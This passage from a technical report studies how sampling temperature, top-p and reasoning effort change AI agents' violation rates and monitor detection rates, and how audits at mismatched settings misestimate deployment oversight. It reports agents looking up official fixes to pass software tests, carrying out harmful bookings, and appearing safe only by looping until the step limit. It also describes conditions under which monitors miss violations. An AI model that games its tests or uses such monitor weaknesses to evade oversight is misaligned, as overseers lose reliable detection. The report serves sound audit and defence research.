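| 80% | 0.16 | 20% | 68% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 40% | 52% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 90% | 82% |

If higher effort lowered the violation rate from 60% to 10%, variance's share of the error would rise from 40% to 90%, but the variance itself would fall by more than half. Two runs would get the same verdict much more often. Hägele and colleagues state that a model can have less error overall and still be more incoherent by their measure. Their finding about reasoning length therefore doesn't show on its own that longer reasoning makes verdicts less stable.

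Two other features of the study limit what it implies for verdicts. On GPQA, the 30 responses to each question were split evenly across ten prompts with different sets of worked examples. Some of the variance therefore comes from changes to the prompt, which wouldn't occur between two runs of one task. In the main results, the frontier models gave a probability for each option, so a change from 60% to 80% counted as variance even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

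Hägele and colleagues converted the answers to the open-ended safety questions into numerical vectors and measured how much the vectors differed. Ten differently worded refusals would differ on that measure, but a monitor would probably pass them all.

The SWE-bench experiment is closer to an agent audit, because the agents used tools and the researchers recorded which unit tests each run passed, but it compared naturally short and long runs. The main result on reasoning budgets comes from GPQA, where the model answers questions without taking actions. The evidence that higher effort makes models slightly more consistent is therefore weakest for agents.

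### Combining the effects on behaviour and detection

These results suggest that effort can change the violation rate in either direction. In the software tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix far more often at xhigh than at low effort, while in *BiasTrace*, gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium than at low effort. Neither study measured how effort affects detection, but their results suggest that the detection rate will probably rise with effort if the monitor reads the chain of thought. Astra shows, however, that the rate may not always rise.

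The table below uses made-up figures. The monitor catches 40% of violations at low effort and 80% at high effort, and it wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs at both effort levels. The violation rates of 16% and 75% are close to the rates in Sun and colleagues' tests.

| Agent's effort | Violation rate | Detection rate | Flag rate | Verdict stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 40% | 8.1% | 85% |
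| High, with equally common violations | 16% | 80% | 14.5% | 75% |
| High, with half as many violations | 8% | 80% | 8.2% | 85% |
| High, with far more violations | 75% | 80% | 60.5% | 52% |

In the second row, the monitor improves while the agent violates exactly as often as before, so the flag rate nearly doubles and verdicts become less stable. In the third row, the agent violates half as often, but the flag rate and stability hardly change, so an auditor who saw only the verdicts would conclude that effort made no difference. In the last row, violations become about 4.7 times as common and flags about 7.5 times as common.

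A change in effort makes verdicts on a task less stable if it moves the flag rate closer to 50%, where stability is lowest, and more stable if it moves the rate further from 50%. Better detection therefore reduces stability when flags are rare, as in the second row. But for an agent that violates in 95% of runs, the same improvement in detection would raise the flag rate from 38% to 76% and stability from 53% to 64%.

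These figures assume that every run has the same chance of a flag. If that chance varies between tasks, the same average flag rate is compatible with a range of stabilities. With a perfect monitor, the violation rates that Sun and colleagues found would imply an average stability of at least 73% at low effort and at least 62.5% at xhigh. Either could be as high as 100% if the agent always looked up the fix on some tasks and never on the others. The data include only one run per task at each effort level, so they can't narrow these ranges, and stability could have risen between low and xhigh.

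Effort can also affect stability by changing how often the agent writes no reasoning. Suppose an agent violates in every run, and its monitor reads only the chain of thought. The monitor catches 90% of the violations when there is reasoning to read and none when there isn't. If half the runs at low effort have no reasoning, the detection rate is 45% and two runs get the same verdict about half the time. If only a tenth have none at high effort, the detection rate is 81% and two runs get the same verdict 69% of the time. The agent's behaviour is consistent at both levels, and most of the disagreement at low effort comes from whether a run contains any reasoning.

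## Which sampling settings an auditor can set or see

An auditor can match an agent's deployment settings only if the provider allows it. On the newest hosted models, that mostly leaves reasoning effort, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all withdrawn temperature and top-p from recent models. Depending on the model, including either setting in a request returns an error or has no effect.

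### What each provider allows

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out temperature and top-p unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that level, so an outside auditor can set their temperature when they don't reason. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have it, so the auditor can never set theirs.

The same rule removes access to log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to pick each token. With them, an auditor could use the temperature formula to calculate how another temperature would change a single decision, without any new runs.

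Anthropic restricted temperature and top-p in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts either setting but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide for that model. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, accepts neither, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. The older Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts both settings, since Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that its text may lack a watermark if a request changes them.

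The evidence that Anthropic's own interface rejects these settings on Opus 4.7 is second-hand but consistent. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer who had worked through Anthropic's migration guide reports that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error. The code editor Cursor had the same problem on Amazon's Bedrock service. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's support staff confirmed that the editor was still sending a temperature the model no longer accepted.

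Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* doesn't mention temperature or top-p, so the restriction probably still applies to this newer model. The model always reasons, and the interface returns an error if a developer tries to turn reasoning off or give it a fixed token budget, which leaves effort as the remaining control.

Google changed its advice within one generation of models. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. An auditor who tested one of those models at T = 0 for repeatability may therefore have tested an agent that performed worse than usual. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to return an error when developers set them in future generations. It suggests that developers who want more consistent output write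 explicit rules into the system instruction. This is a poor substitute for an auditor, because an agent with different instructions is no longer the deployed agent.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning effort (default) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable | Low to max (medium) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only at effort "none" | None to max (medium) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Probably rejected | Low to max (medium) |
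| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reportedly rejected | Low to max (high) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently accepted | Low to high, and max (high) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Adjustable (medium) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Adjustable (minimal) |

Open-weight models are the exception because anyone who runs the weights also runs the sampling software, so they can choose any temperature and top-p and read every token of the chain of thought. Programming tools still support setting these sampling options. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, for example, explains how to pass them to Ollama, a program that runs such models locally. The effort levels, however, depend on how the developer trained the model. If a company hosts the model for others, its interface may restrict the settings.

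### Settings that fail without an error

An auditor will notice a rejected request, but the output won't show that a setting was ignored. The auditor may then publish a result "at temperature 0" from runs that used the default temperature.

When a developer sends Opus 4.7 a temperature through OpenRouter, the request succeeds but the temperature has no effect. Until 22 June 2026, setting effort could similarly have no effect, because OpenRouter ignored its reasoning.effort parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Its other parameter for setting effort, verbosity, did work on those models.

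Suppose an auditor used reasoning.effort in May 2026 to compare Opus 4.7 at low and high effort. Both sets of runs would presumably have used the default effort, which is high, so the auditor would have concluded that effort makes no difference. A second auditor who used verbosity could have found a large difference in the same model. If the first auditor repeated the test in July with the same code, the results might change, and it would look as though Anthropic had altered the model.

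Other software between the auditor and the model can also change a setting:

- OpenRouter lowers "xhigh" and "max" to "high" on older Claude models that lack those levels.
- LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, launch-day documentation for a similar gateway, states that all five reasoning_effort values for Opus 4.7 become the same adaptive-thinking setting. "Low" and "max" would then be the same request, unless the developer controlled the depth of thinking in some other way.
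- An agent program described in Polymech's *openai temperature compatibility* resets the user's temperature to 1 for OpenAI's reasoning models.

The same interface can ignore one unsupported setting and reject another. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a custom temperature has no effect, but a custom frequency penalty (a setting that discourages repetition) causes an error. An auditor who fixes that error could easily assume that the remaining settings work. By contrast, Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* states that its service rejects an unsupported effort level rather than silently changing it.

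These rules also cast doubt on a result from the trading scenario. Libert and colleagues reported that GPT-5 almost never committed a violation at any of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. But in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who set GPT-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported." Other developers in the thread describe the same restriction for OpenAI's reasoning models generally. Unless Libert and colleagues had unusual access, some layer of software may have dropped the temperature setting, in which case all eleven tests ran at T = 1. The low violation rate would still stand, but it wouldn't be evidence that temperature has no effect on GPT-5.

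A short test can catch some of these failures. The auditor could ask a model 20 times at T = 0 to name an animal. If no animal has more than a 50% chance at the default temperature, 20 identical answers would show that the setting works, because they would occur by luck at most about twice in a million tests. Varied answers are weaker evidence that it doesn't, because greedy decoding can also vary on a shared server. For effort, the auditor can compare output token counts at the lowest and highest levels on a hard problem.

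### Defaults that change

A setting that an auditor leaves out can change, because providers change their defaults. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% chance of choosing a harmless token and a 0.5% chance of choosing one that starts a violation. At a top-p of 0.999, the violating token appears in about 5 of every 1,000 runs. At 0.99, the harmless token alone reaches the threshold, so the agent never samples the violating one. An auditor who never set top-p would see the violation rate fall to zero without having changed anything.

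Changes to default effort can have larger effects. GPT-5 defaults to medium effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. A developer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists medium for GPT-5.6. If an auditor runs the same code on all three without setting an effort level, GPT-5.2 won't reason, so a monitor that depends on the chain of thought will have nothing to read for that model.

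A model's default reasoning effort also determines whether it accepts a temperature setting. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer complains that when a request doesn't specify an effort level, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature but GPT-5.5 does not.

Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high, so a request that omits effort now runs one level lower. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. An auditor who relies on the default therefore can't tell from the documentation whether Opus 5.5 will reason more or less than Opus 5.

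These are the defaults for developers. Anthropic's tutorial for Claude users, *What does Claude's effort setting control*, explains that a consumer product can use a different level and that its users may be able to change it. Real use therefore mixes effort levels in proportions that only the provider knows. Without those proportions, an auditor couldn't calculate the overall flag rate, even with a perfect measurement of the rate at every level.

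### What happens inside a run

A single run can also mix effort levels. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers change the effort partway through a conversation on some models, for example to use less reasoning on routine steps. An audit that holds the effort at medium wouldn't reproduce a deployed agent that switches between low and high, even if the average amount of reasoning were the same.

Within one effort level, the model still varies how much it reasons. According to Anthropic, Claude can skip thinking on simpler problems at lower levels, and at any level when a request only passes back a tool's result. The Gemini 3 series also varies its reasoning by default, which Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* calls "dynamic thinking". Easy test tasks may therefore produce less reasoning than difficult real ones at the same setting.

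The model itself may change during a run. If a safety classifier on Opus 5.5 declines a request, a developer can have the service retry it on another model. Most other Claude models can't read Opus 5.5's reasoning, so Anthropic's interface removes it and processes the request without it. Developers can ask for a report of these removals, but an auditor who sees only the finished product may not know that two models produced the run.

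A model's name also may not show which model handles a request. OpenAI says publicly that it sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol. If it later points that name at another model, an auditor who recorded only the short name can't tell from that record which model ran.

### What reasoning an outsider can read

Auditors often can't see an agent's reasoning. On Opus 5.5, the interface returns empty reasoning fields by default. The short notes the model writes between tool calls now go in those fields too, so they are also missing unless the developer requests the text. A monitor that relied on these notes from Opus 5 would lose them after an upgrade without any error, and its detection rate could fall even if the agent's behavior didn't change.

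An auditor who asks for the reasoning text may get only a summary. The developer on the Devtalk forum describes this for Opus 4.7, and AG2 (2025), a toolkit for building agents, offers only summaries for Gemini. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes encrypted reasoning items, which a developer can send back to the model to continue a conversation but can't read. Asking the agent to write out its thoughts isn't a reliable workaround, because Opus 5.5 may decline requests that push it to reproduce its internal reasoning.

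A summary of the reasoning may leave out the one sentence that reveals a violation. OpenAI measured detection rates for monitors that read the full chain of thought, so those rates are probably too high for an outside monitor that reads summaries, and they don't apply to one that receives no reasoning. OpenAI also runs its own misalignment monitoring on GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI and an outside auditor may be judging different records of the same run.

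### What an auditor can still match

An outsider can't run a temperature sweep on models that reject or ignore temperature, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the eleven-temperature trading test on GPT-6 Astra. A sweep is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra at effort "none", but it would describe an agent that doesn't reason, while most deployments at the default effort will use one that does.

Preventing users from changing the temperature removes one source of error, because an auditor and a company that use the same model through the public interface probably get the same temperature. A mismatch is more likely when the provider deploys the agent itself, since its own products could use settings that outsiders can't select, or when the provider changes a hidden setting between the audit and deployment.

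Effort is the main setting that the company and the auditor can still choose differently, and it affects both behaviour and detection. The interface and the limit on output length can also matter. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface only at effort "none", while the newer Responses interface lets them reason and use tools. An agent deployed through one interface and audited through the other might therefore reason in only one of them. On Claude, the output limit covers reasoning and the reply together. Anthropic recommends the maximum of 128,000 tokens for coding agents on Sonnet 5.5. An auditor who sets a much lower limit to save money could cut off runs before a violation occurs.

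The same restrictions apply when one of these models is the monitor. Many auditors set a monitor's temperature to 0 to get steadier verdicts. They can't do this with GPT-6 Astra, and with Gemini 3.6 Flash they may think they have when they haven't. They can still measure how much the monitor's verdicts vary by having it reread the same transcripts.

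## How audits at the wrong settings misestimate detection rates

An auditor who doesn't know the deployment settings, or can't match them, tests the monitor on a different distribution of runs from the one in deployment. The measured detection rate can be far from the deployment rate, even after thousands of tests.

### Two ways a mismatch biases the result

The auditor wants to know what share of violating runs the monitor will flag in deployment. Suppose task i makes up a share wᵢ of deployment runs. At the deployment settings, the agent violates in a share aᵢ of those runs, and the monitor catches a share tᵢ of the violations. The detection rate over the whole deployment is

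D = Σ wᵢaᵢtᵢ / Σ wᵢaᵢ

An audit at other settings measures different values of both aᵢ and tᵢ.

The violation rates act as weights in this formula, so D can change even if the monitor's detection rate on each task stays the same. Suppose half the runs are on tasks where violations are conspicuous and the monitor catches 95% of them, and half are on tasks where violations are subtle and it catches 45%. At high effort, the agent violates in 1.8% of runs on the conspicuous tasks and 0.2% on the subtle ones, so D is 90%. At low effort, the rates are 0.6% and 1.4%, so D is 60%. The agent violates in 1% of all runs at both effort levels. If every violation rate had doubled instead, D would have stayed the same, although the monitor would have missed twice as many violations.

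The monitor's detection and false positive rates on a single task can also change, because the settings affect the text it reads. Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument about different systems, using an example of two that each produce undesirable responses half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it flags 46% of one system's responses and 60% of the other's. Those figures imply a detection rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The calculation doesn't depend on the systems being different models, so the argument also applies to one agent under two settings.

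They also cite evidence that judges' error rates vary with what they are grading. Two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Another study found that measured attack success fell as responses got longer, plausibly because the judge's errors varied with length, which reasoning effort also changes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a larger error. In tests of whether agents would kill someone in a fictional scenario, an earlier grader had flagged about twice as many runs as it should have, and the size of the error depended on which model it was grading.

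### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose a company will run an agent 10,000 times, and 1% of the runs will contain a violation. The monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. An auditor tests the agent at high reasoning effort and finds a detection rate of 90%, but the company deploys it at low effort, where the rate is 60%.

| | Predicted from the audit | Actual deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Violating runs | 100 | 100 |
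| Violations caught | 90 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Total flags | 189 | 159 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 38% |

The monitor misses four times as many violations as the audit predicted, but the company sees only the flags, which are fewer than expected. If it uses the audited error rates to correct the flag rate, it will estimate that the agent committed about 66 violations and the monitor missed 7. The company would conclude that the agent behaves better in deployment than in the audit, when in fact the monitor is catching a smaller share of violations.

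The share of correct flags can rise even when the monitor misses more violations. If low effort also doubled the violation rate to 2%, the monitor would catch 120 violations, miss 80 and raise 98 false alarms. About 55% of its flags would be correct, a higher share than the audit predicted, but it would miss eight times as many violations as predicted.

### The likely direction of common errors

| Mismatch | Violation rate in the audit | Detection rate in the audit |
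|---|---|---|
| Greedy audit, sampled deployment | Too low where violations are rare, too high where they are common | Undefined if the audit finds no violations, otherwise uncertain |
| High-effort audit, low-effort deployment | Could be too high or too low | Probably too high if the monitor reads the chain of thought |
| Narrow top-p in the audit, wide in deployment | Probably too low where violations are rare | Possibly too high |
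| One setting for users with many settings | Could be too high or too low | Could be too high or too low |

*Stochastic CHAOS* describes prompts that look safe in greedy audits because the greedy answer is harmless, although perhaps 1–10% of sampled answers are harmful. A user who sampled ten answers to such a prompt would have a 10–65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Hosted models' sampling can be far from greedy even when nobody has chosen a temperature. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by agents, tested three hosted models through software that offered no temperature setting. It estimated their effective temperatures by measuring how often a locally run model repeated its decisions at six temperatures from 0 to 1, then looking up the hosted models' repeat rates on that curve. The estimates were about 0.85, 0.56 and 0.47. They are only valid if temperature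 affects repeat rates similarly in different models, but an audit at T = 0 would probably be a poor match for any of the three.

A greedy audit's error can be small for some prompts. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) took prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at T = 2. Only 0.72–1.40% of the new answers were harmful, where a greedy audit would have reported zero. But that rate is about as high as the entire violation rate in the 10,000-run example. The test also excluded prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, where the risk may be greater. In one of the models, internal features associated with refusal were active less often at T = 2 than at T = 1.

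A higher temperature can also make verdicts less stable without making the model more harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the share of requests whose label changed between attempts rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. Yet across the four models, compliance with harmful requests was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at T = 1 may have been too incoherent to help anyone. An auditor couldn't have predicted from the change in temperature alone whether the violation rate would rise or fall.

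**High-effort audits.** Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, show that reasoning can change both how often an agent causes harm and how much evidence it leaves. They gave computer-using agents office tasks in which each screen looks harmless, but the facts on different screens combine to make the task dangerous. In one task, the agent is asked to book a 40 °C hot tub for a pregnant client whose record says to avoid water above 38 °C. Server logs showed whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the harm rates don't depend on a language-model monitor.

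Four models carried out the harmful action in 71–92% of runs without reasoning and in 18–52% with high-effort reasoning. The largest drop was in the newer of two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 70.9% to 17.5%, so an audit with high-effort reasoning would find only about a quarter of the harm this agent causes without reasoning.

Without reasoning, the older version also stated the danger in only 0.9% of its harmful runs, compared with at least 63–69% with reasoning. Suppose a monitor flags a run only if the agent states the danger and goes ahead anyway. In 1,000 runs with reasoning, it would miss at most about 190 of about 519 harmful runs. In 1,000 runs without reasoning, it would miss about 773 of 780. Zhou and colleagues didn't test such a monitor, and one that could see the screens might detect the danger even if the agent didn't state it. Turning reasoning off is also a bigger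 change than lowering the effort. But the example shows how a mismatch between audit and deployment settings can make an audit underestimate both the number of violations and the share that the monitor misses.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always reduce violations. GPT-5.6-sol looked up official fixes much more often at higher effort. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of chats with several images in which stronger reasoning made attacks more successful because it helped the model decode a hidden request. Reasoning can help an agent notice a danger or find a way to break a rule, and the auditor may not know in advance which effect will be larger.

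An agent can also look safe at high effort because it doesn't finish its tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs at low effort and 0.2% at high effort, but it looped until it reached the step limit in 93% of the high-effort runs. It completed 83.6% of the harmless versions of the tasks at low effort and only 24.2% at high effort. Much of the apparent improvement could disappear in a deployment with a higher step limit.

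Most of the evidence that top-p affects detection comes from tests of tools that distinguish AI-written text from human text. *DetectGPT* (2023) found that these detectors generally did better on text sampled with a top-p of 0.96 than on text sampled without a cut-off. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) tested detectors on text written by Llama 3.2 3B under 37 decoding settings. Detectors that scored an AUC of 0.99 under some settings scored as low as 0.01 under others. An AUC of 0.01 means that a detector almost always ranked human text as more machine-like than AI text.

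Many of these detectors assume that human writing has higher perplexity than AI writing, meaning that it is harder for a language model to predict. The human texts had an average perplexity of about 14. The AI texts averaged 2.7 at a top-p of 0.5 but 38 at T = 1 without a cut-off, so the assumption held only at the first setting. A monitor that looks for rule-breaking doesn't usually rely on perplexity, so its accuracy may change much less. An auditor who tests it only on text generated at a low top-p could still overestimate how well it handles unusual text.

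Top-p may have little effect on the violation rate itself. In *SafeChain* (2025), raising the temperature to 1.2 lowered one reasoning model's safety score from 30% to below 20%, but changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

If users choose their own settings, the overall detection rate depends on how many runs use each setting and how common violations are in those runs. Suppose half the runs use low effort, where the monitor catches 60% of violations, and half use high effort, where it catches 90%. If violations are equally common at both levels, the monitor catches 75% of them overall. If they are three times as common at low effort, it catches 67.5%, and if they are three times as common at high effort, it catches 82.5%. An audit at medium effort could produce a rate above or below any of these figures.

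Testing at a typical temperature has the same problem. If half of DeepSeek's users in the trading scenario chose T = 0 (5.3% violations) and half chose T = 1, their average violation rate would be below 30%, because the rate at T = 1 was lower than the peak of 53.3% at T = 0.6. An auditor who tested only at T = 0.6 would report 53.3%, more than 1.8 times the users' average.

### Alert thresholds set on audit runs

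If a monitor gives suspicion scores, an auditor can set its alert threshold so that it flags, for example, 1% of harmless audit runs. If the deployment settings change the scores of harmless runs, the false positive rate will no longer be 1%.

Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the auditor sets the threshold where 1% of them exceed it. At that threshold, the monitor catches 90% of violations. The deployment settings then shift every score by the same amount:

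| Shift in deployment scores | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms in 9,900 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 90% | 99 |
| Up by 0.3 | 2.1% | 94% | 212 |
| Down by 0.3 | 0.4% | 84% | 43 |

The monitor ranks violating runs above harmless ones equally well in every row. Scores might shift up at high effort if the agent's reasoning includes bad ideas that it later rejects. A threshold set in a low-effort audit would then cause too many false alarms in a high-effort deployment, while a threshold set in a high-effort audit would miss too many violations in a low-effort one. Missed violations are harder to notice because the operator just sees fewer alerts.

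*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on different harmless traffic. Several experiments show it failing, though they changed the tasks or texts and not the sampling settings:

- In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. On new harmless tasks, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). With no alerts in 192 independent replies, the true rate on the calibration tasks would probably be below 1.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
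- Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that used the internal activations of an agent. Thresholds intended to cause false alarms in 10% of cases caused them in 18.7–20.0% of test cases.
- In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold that 10% of scores should have exceeded was exceeded by 3.8% on one kind of text and 12.7% on another, so the error can go in either direction.

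A higher alert threshold is only a partial solution because it also reduces detection. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, raising the threshold to eliminate the calibration alerts reduced the real problems caught for one model from 11 of 19 to 1. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold intended for a 5% false alarm rate.

More calibration data doesn't correct for the wrong settings either. Gao calculates that an auditor needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is at most 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a limit of 1%. But the guarantee applies only if deployment cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. With 10,000 calibration runs at the wrong effort level, the auditor could set a precise threshold for that level but would have no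 guarantee about the false alarm rate in deployment.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives an upper limit on the average false alarm rate when the distribution of harmless texts changes after calibration. The limit is the calibrated rate plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between each text's old and new probabilities. If the calibrated rate is 1% and the distance is 5 percentage points, the average false alarm rate is at most 6%.

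The limit is much less useful for long agent runs. Suppose a harmless phrase has a 5% chance of appearing at one temperature and a 19% chance at another. The distance is 14 points for one opportunity, but nearly 70 points for twenty independent opportunities. The formula then allows a false alarm rate anywhere up to about 70%, even though the monitor may ignore the phrase, in which case the rate won't change.

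### What an offline audit can't reveal

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, study a more general limit on audits that use only evidence from before deployment. They imagine two deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical audit records. Any rule based on the record alone must give both the same verdict, so it will either approve the harmful deployment or block the safe one.

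If the rule can also abstain, and does so with probability r, the probabilities of "deploy" and "hold" add up to 1 − r, so at least one of them is (1 − r)/2 or more. A rule that abstains 20% of the time must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two deployments.

An auditor who tests an agent at high effort without knowing its deployment settings can't tell how many violations the monitor will miss in deployment. Suppose one company runs the agent at high effort, with 10 missed violations in 10,000 runs, and another runs it at low effort, with 40. The high-effort audit would give the same 90% detection rate for both, and repeating it would only make that estimate more precise. Knowing the effort level would let the auditor distinguish the two companies, but the auditor would still need evidence of how the monitor performs at low effort.

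Behera and Payal turned the argument into a benchmark of 272 pairs of simulated deployments, covering access permissions, scheduling and shared servers. Each pair went through 50 rounds of updates, and in all 13,600 rounds the audit inputs for the safe and harmful versions were identical byte for byte, and nine decision rules produced the same decisions for both. The researchers built the pairs to be this way, so the result confirms that the benchmark works as intended but doesn't show how often real audits face the problem.

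The researchers then collected data on actual harms after deployment. With 20,000 attempted observations per simulated deployment, their method met its standard for telling safe from harmful in all 272 pairs. In a separate test of 18 combinations of safety margin, group size and missing data, the method gave reliable answers within 20,000 attempted observations for only four, because small margins, rare groups and missing outcomes all increase the data needed.

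The method also requires someone to observe whether harm occurred. The company in the 10,000-run example has only the monitor's flags, so it has no information about the 40 violations the monitor missed.

### When a mismatch matters less

Some behaviours barely change with temperature. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to adopt an opinion as more of their group held it. The curves for two models were almost the same at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. *First Things First* (2026) reports that one model's tendency to refuse was stable from T = 0 to T = 1, and that its answers to individual questions mostly stayed the same. *Beacon* (2025), a study of models' tendency to flatter or agree with users, found only mild changes between T = 0.5 and T = 1, though two of its three models broke down at T = 2.

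These results don't justify assuming that a new agent will be stable. Qwen's violation rate in the trading scenario rose steeply between T = 0 and T = 0.3, so a behaviour that is steady over a similar range in one test can change greatly in another.

A flat result can also come from varying the wrong setting. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) tested attacks on agents that were talking to simulated users, and it varied the simulated user's temperature rather than the agent's. As that temperature rose from 0 to 1, the attacks succeeded 28.4%, 28.1% and 27.0% of the time, with no significant difference. The average also hid a larger change in one set of tasks, where the agent's success rate rose by 15 points.

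Reasoning had a larger effect than temperature in *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which studied how agents divide a budget of measurements between new candidates and ones they have already tested. Running the agents at T = 1 changed the share of repeat tests by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Turning reasoning on in two of the models lowered that share by 7.5–12.4 points. The Opus result may not reflect temperature, because the setting may never have reached the model. The study didn't measure safety, but it suggests that an auditor with limited time should match the agent's reasoning setting before its temperature.

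An audit at the wrong settings can still rank conditions correctly even if it misestimates their rates. Zhou and colleagues compared runs where the danger was apparent only across multiple screens with runs where an email or the user's instructions stated it. With or without reasoning, agents caused the most harm when nobody stated the danger and the least when the user did. The ranking of models was less stable. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest harm rate without reasoning, at 91.6% against 78.0% for the older DeepSeek version, but with reasoning DeepSeek's rate was slightly higher, at 51.9% against 47.3%. The second gap could be due to chance, so reasoning may have made the two models about equal instead of reversing their order.

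A change in settings can also affect one measure and leave another intact. In *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), three language models played games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. Under greedy decoding, the models' choices never varied with the state of the game in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At a temperature of 0.2, that number fell to 5. An auditor who used only greedy runs could have concluded that the models were ignoring the game in about a third of the combinations. But the findings about the models' beliefs about their opponents' hidden cards or moves, and about how well their actions fitted those beliefs, held at both settings.

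## Designing an audit that estimates deployment detection rates

An auditor should choose the settings before the number of runs, because extra runs can't correct for the wrong settings. The sample must then cover variation between tasks, between runs of the same task, and between the monitor's verdicts on the same output.

### Sampling at the deployment settings

A basic audit has four steps:

1. Record the agent's deployment settings and the share of runs that use each combination.
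2. Draw tasks that resemble deployment traffic, and run the agent on each one several times at those settings.
3. Find out which runs contain a violation without relying on the monitor.
4. Have the monitor judge every run once, then judge a random subset of the same outputs again.

If deployed runs use several combinations of settings, the auditor can sample each in proportion to its share. Rare combinations may then get too few runs. For example, if 10% of deployed runs use high effort, a proportional audit of 1,000 runs includes 100 high-effort runs. The auditor could instead do 300 high-effort runs and count each as a third of a run. If a provider hides or fixes a setting, the closest substitute is to test the deployed product.

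Lowering the agent's temperature to get steadier results doesn't help. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows why, using a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly at T = 1 is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. The variance of a single score is 1/4 at T = 1, and it is still 1/4 at T = 0, where the model always passes or always fails each question. At T = 1, two thirds of that variance comes from sampling, and the auditor can reduce this part by repeating each question and averaging the scores. At T = 0, all of it comes from differences between questions, so repeats don't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview, which solved fewer tasks at T = 0 than at T = 1.

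Finding the violations is often the hardest step. For some tasks, a program can do it, for example by checking whether a payment went to a forbidden account. Otherwise, people have to read a sample of runs, including runs that the monitor passed. In the 10,000-run example from the previous section, the monitor missed 40 violations among 9,841 unflagged runs, so a reviewer reading 500 of those at random would find about two. Tasks that a program can check are therefore much more useful for measuring detection.

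### Tasks, runs or verdicts

Suppose an audit has n tasks, K runs per task and J verdicts per run. The variance of its average flag rate is

(B + W/K + M/(KJ)) / n

B is the variance in flag rates between tasks, W is the variance between runs of one task, and M is the variance between readings of one output. Miller derives the formula for one source of noise within each question, and the last term follows from applying the same reasoning to repeated verdicts.

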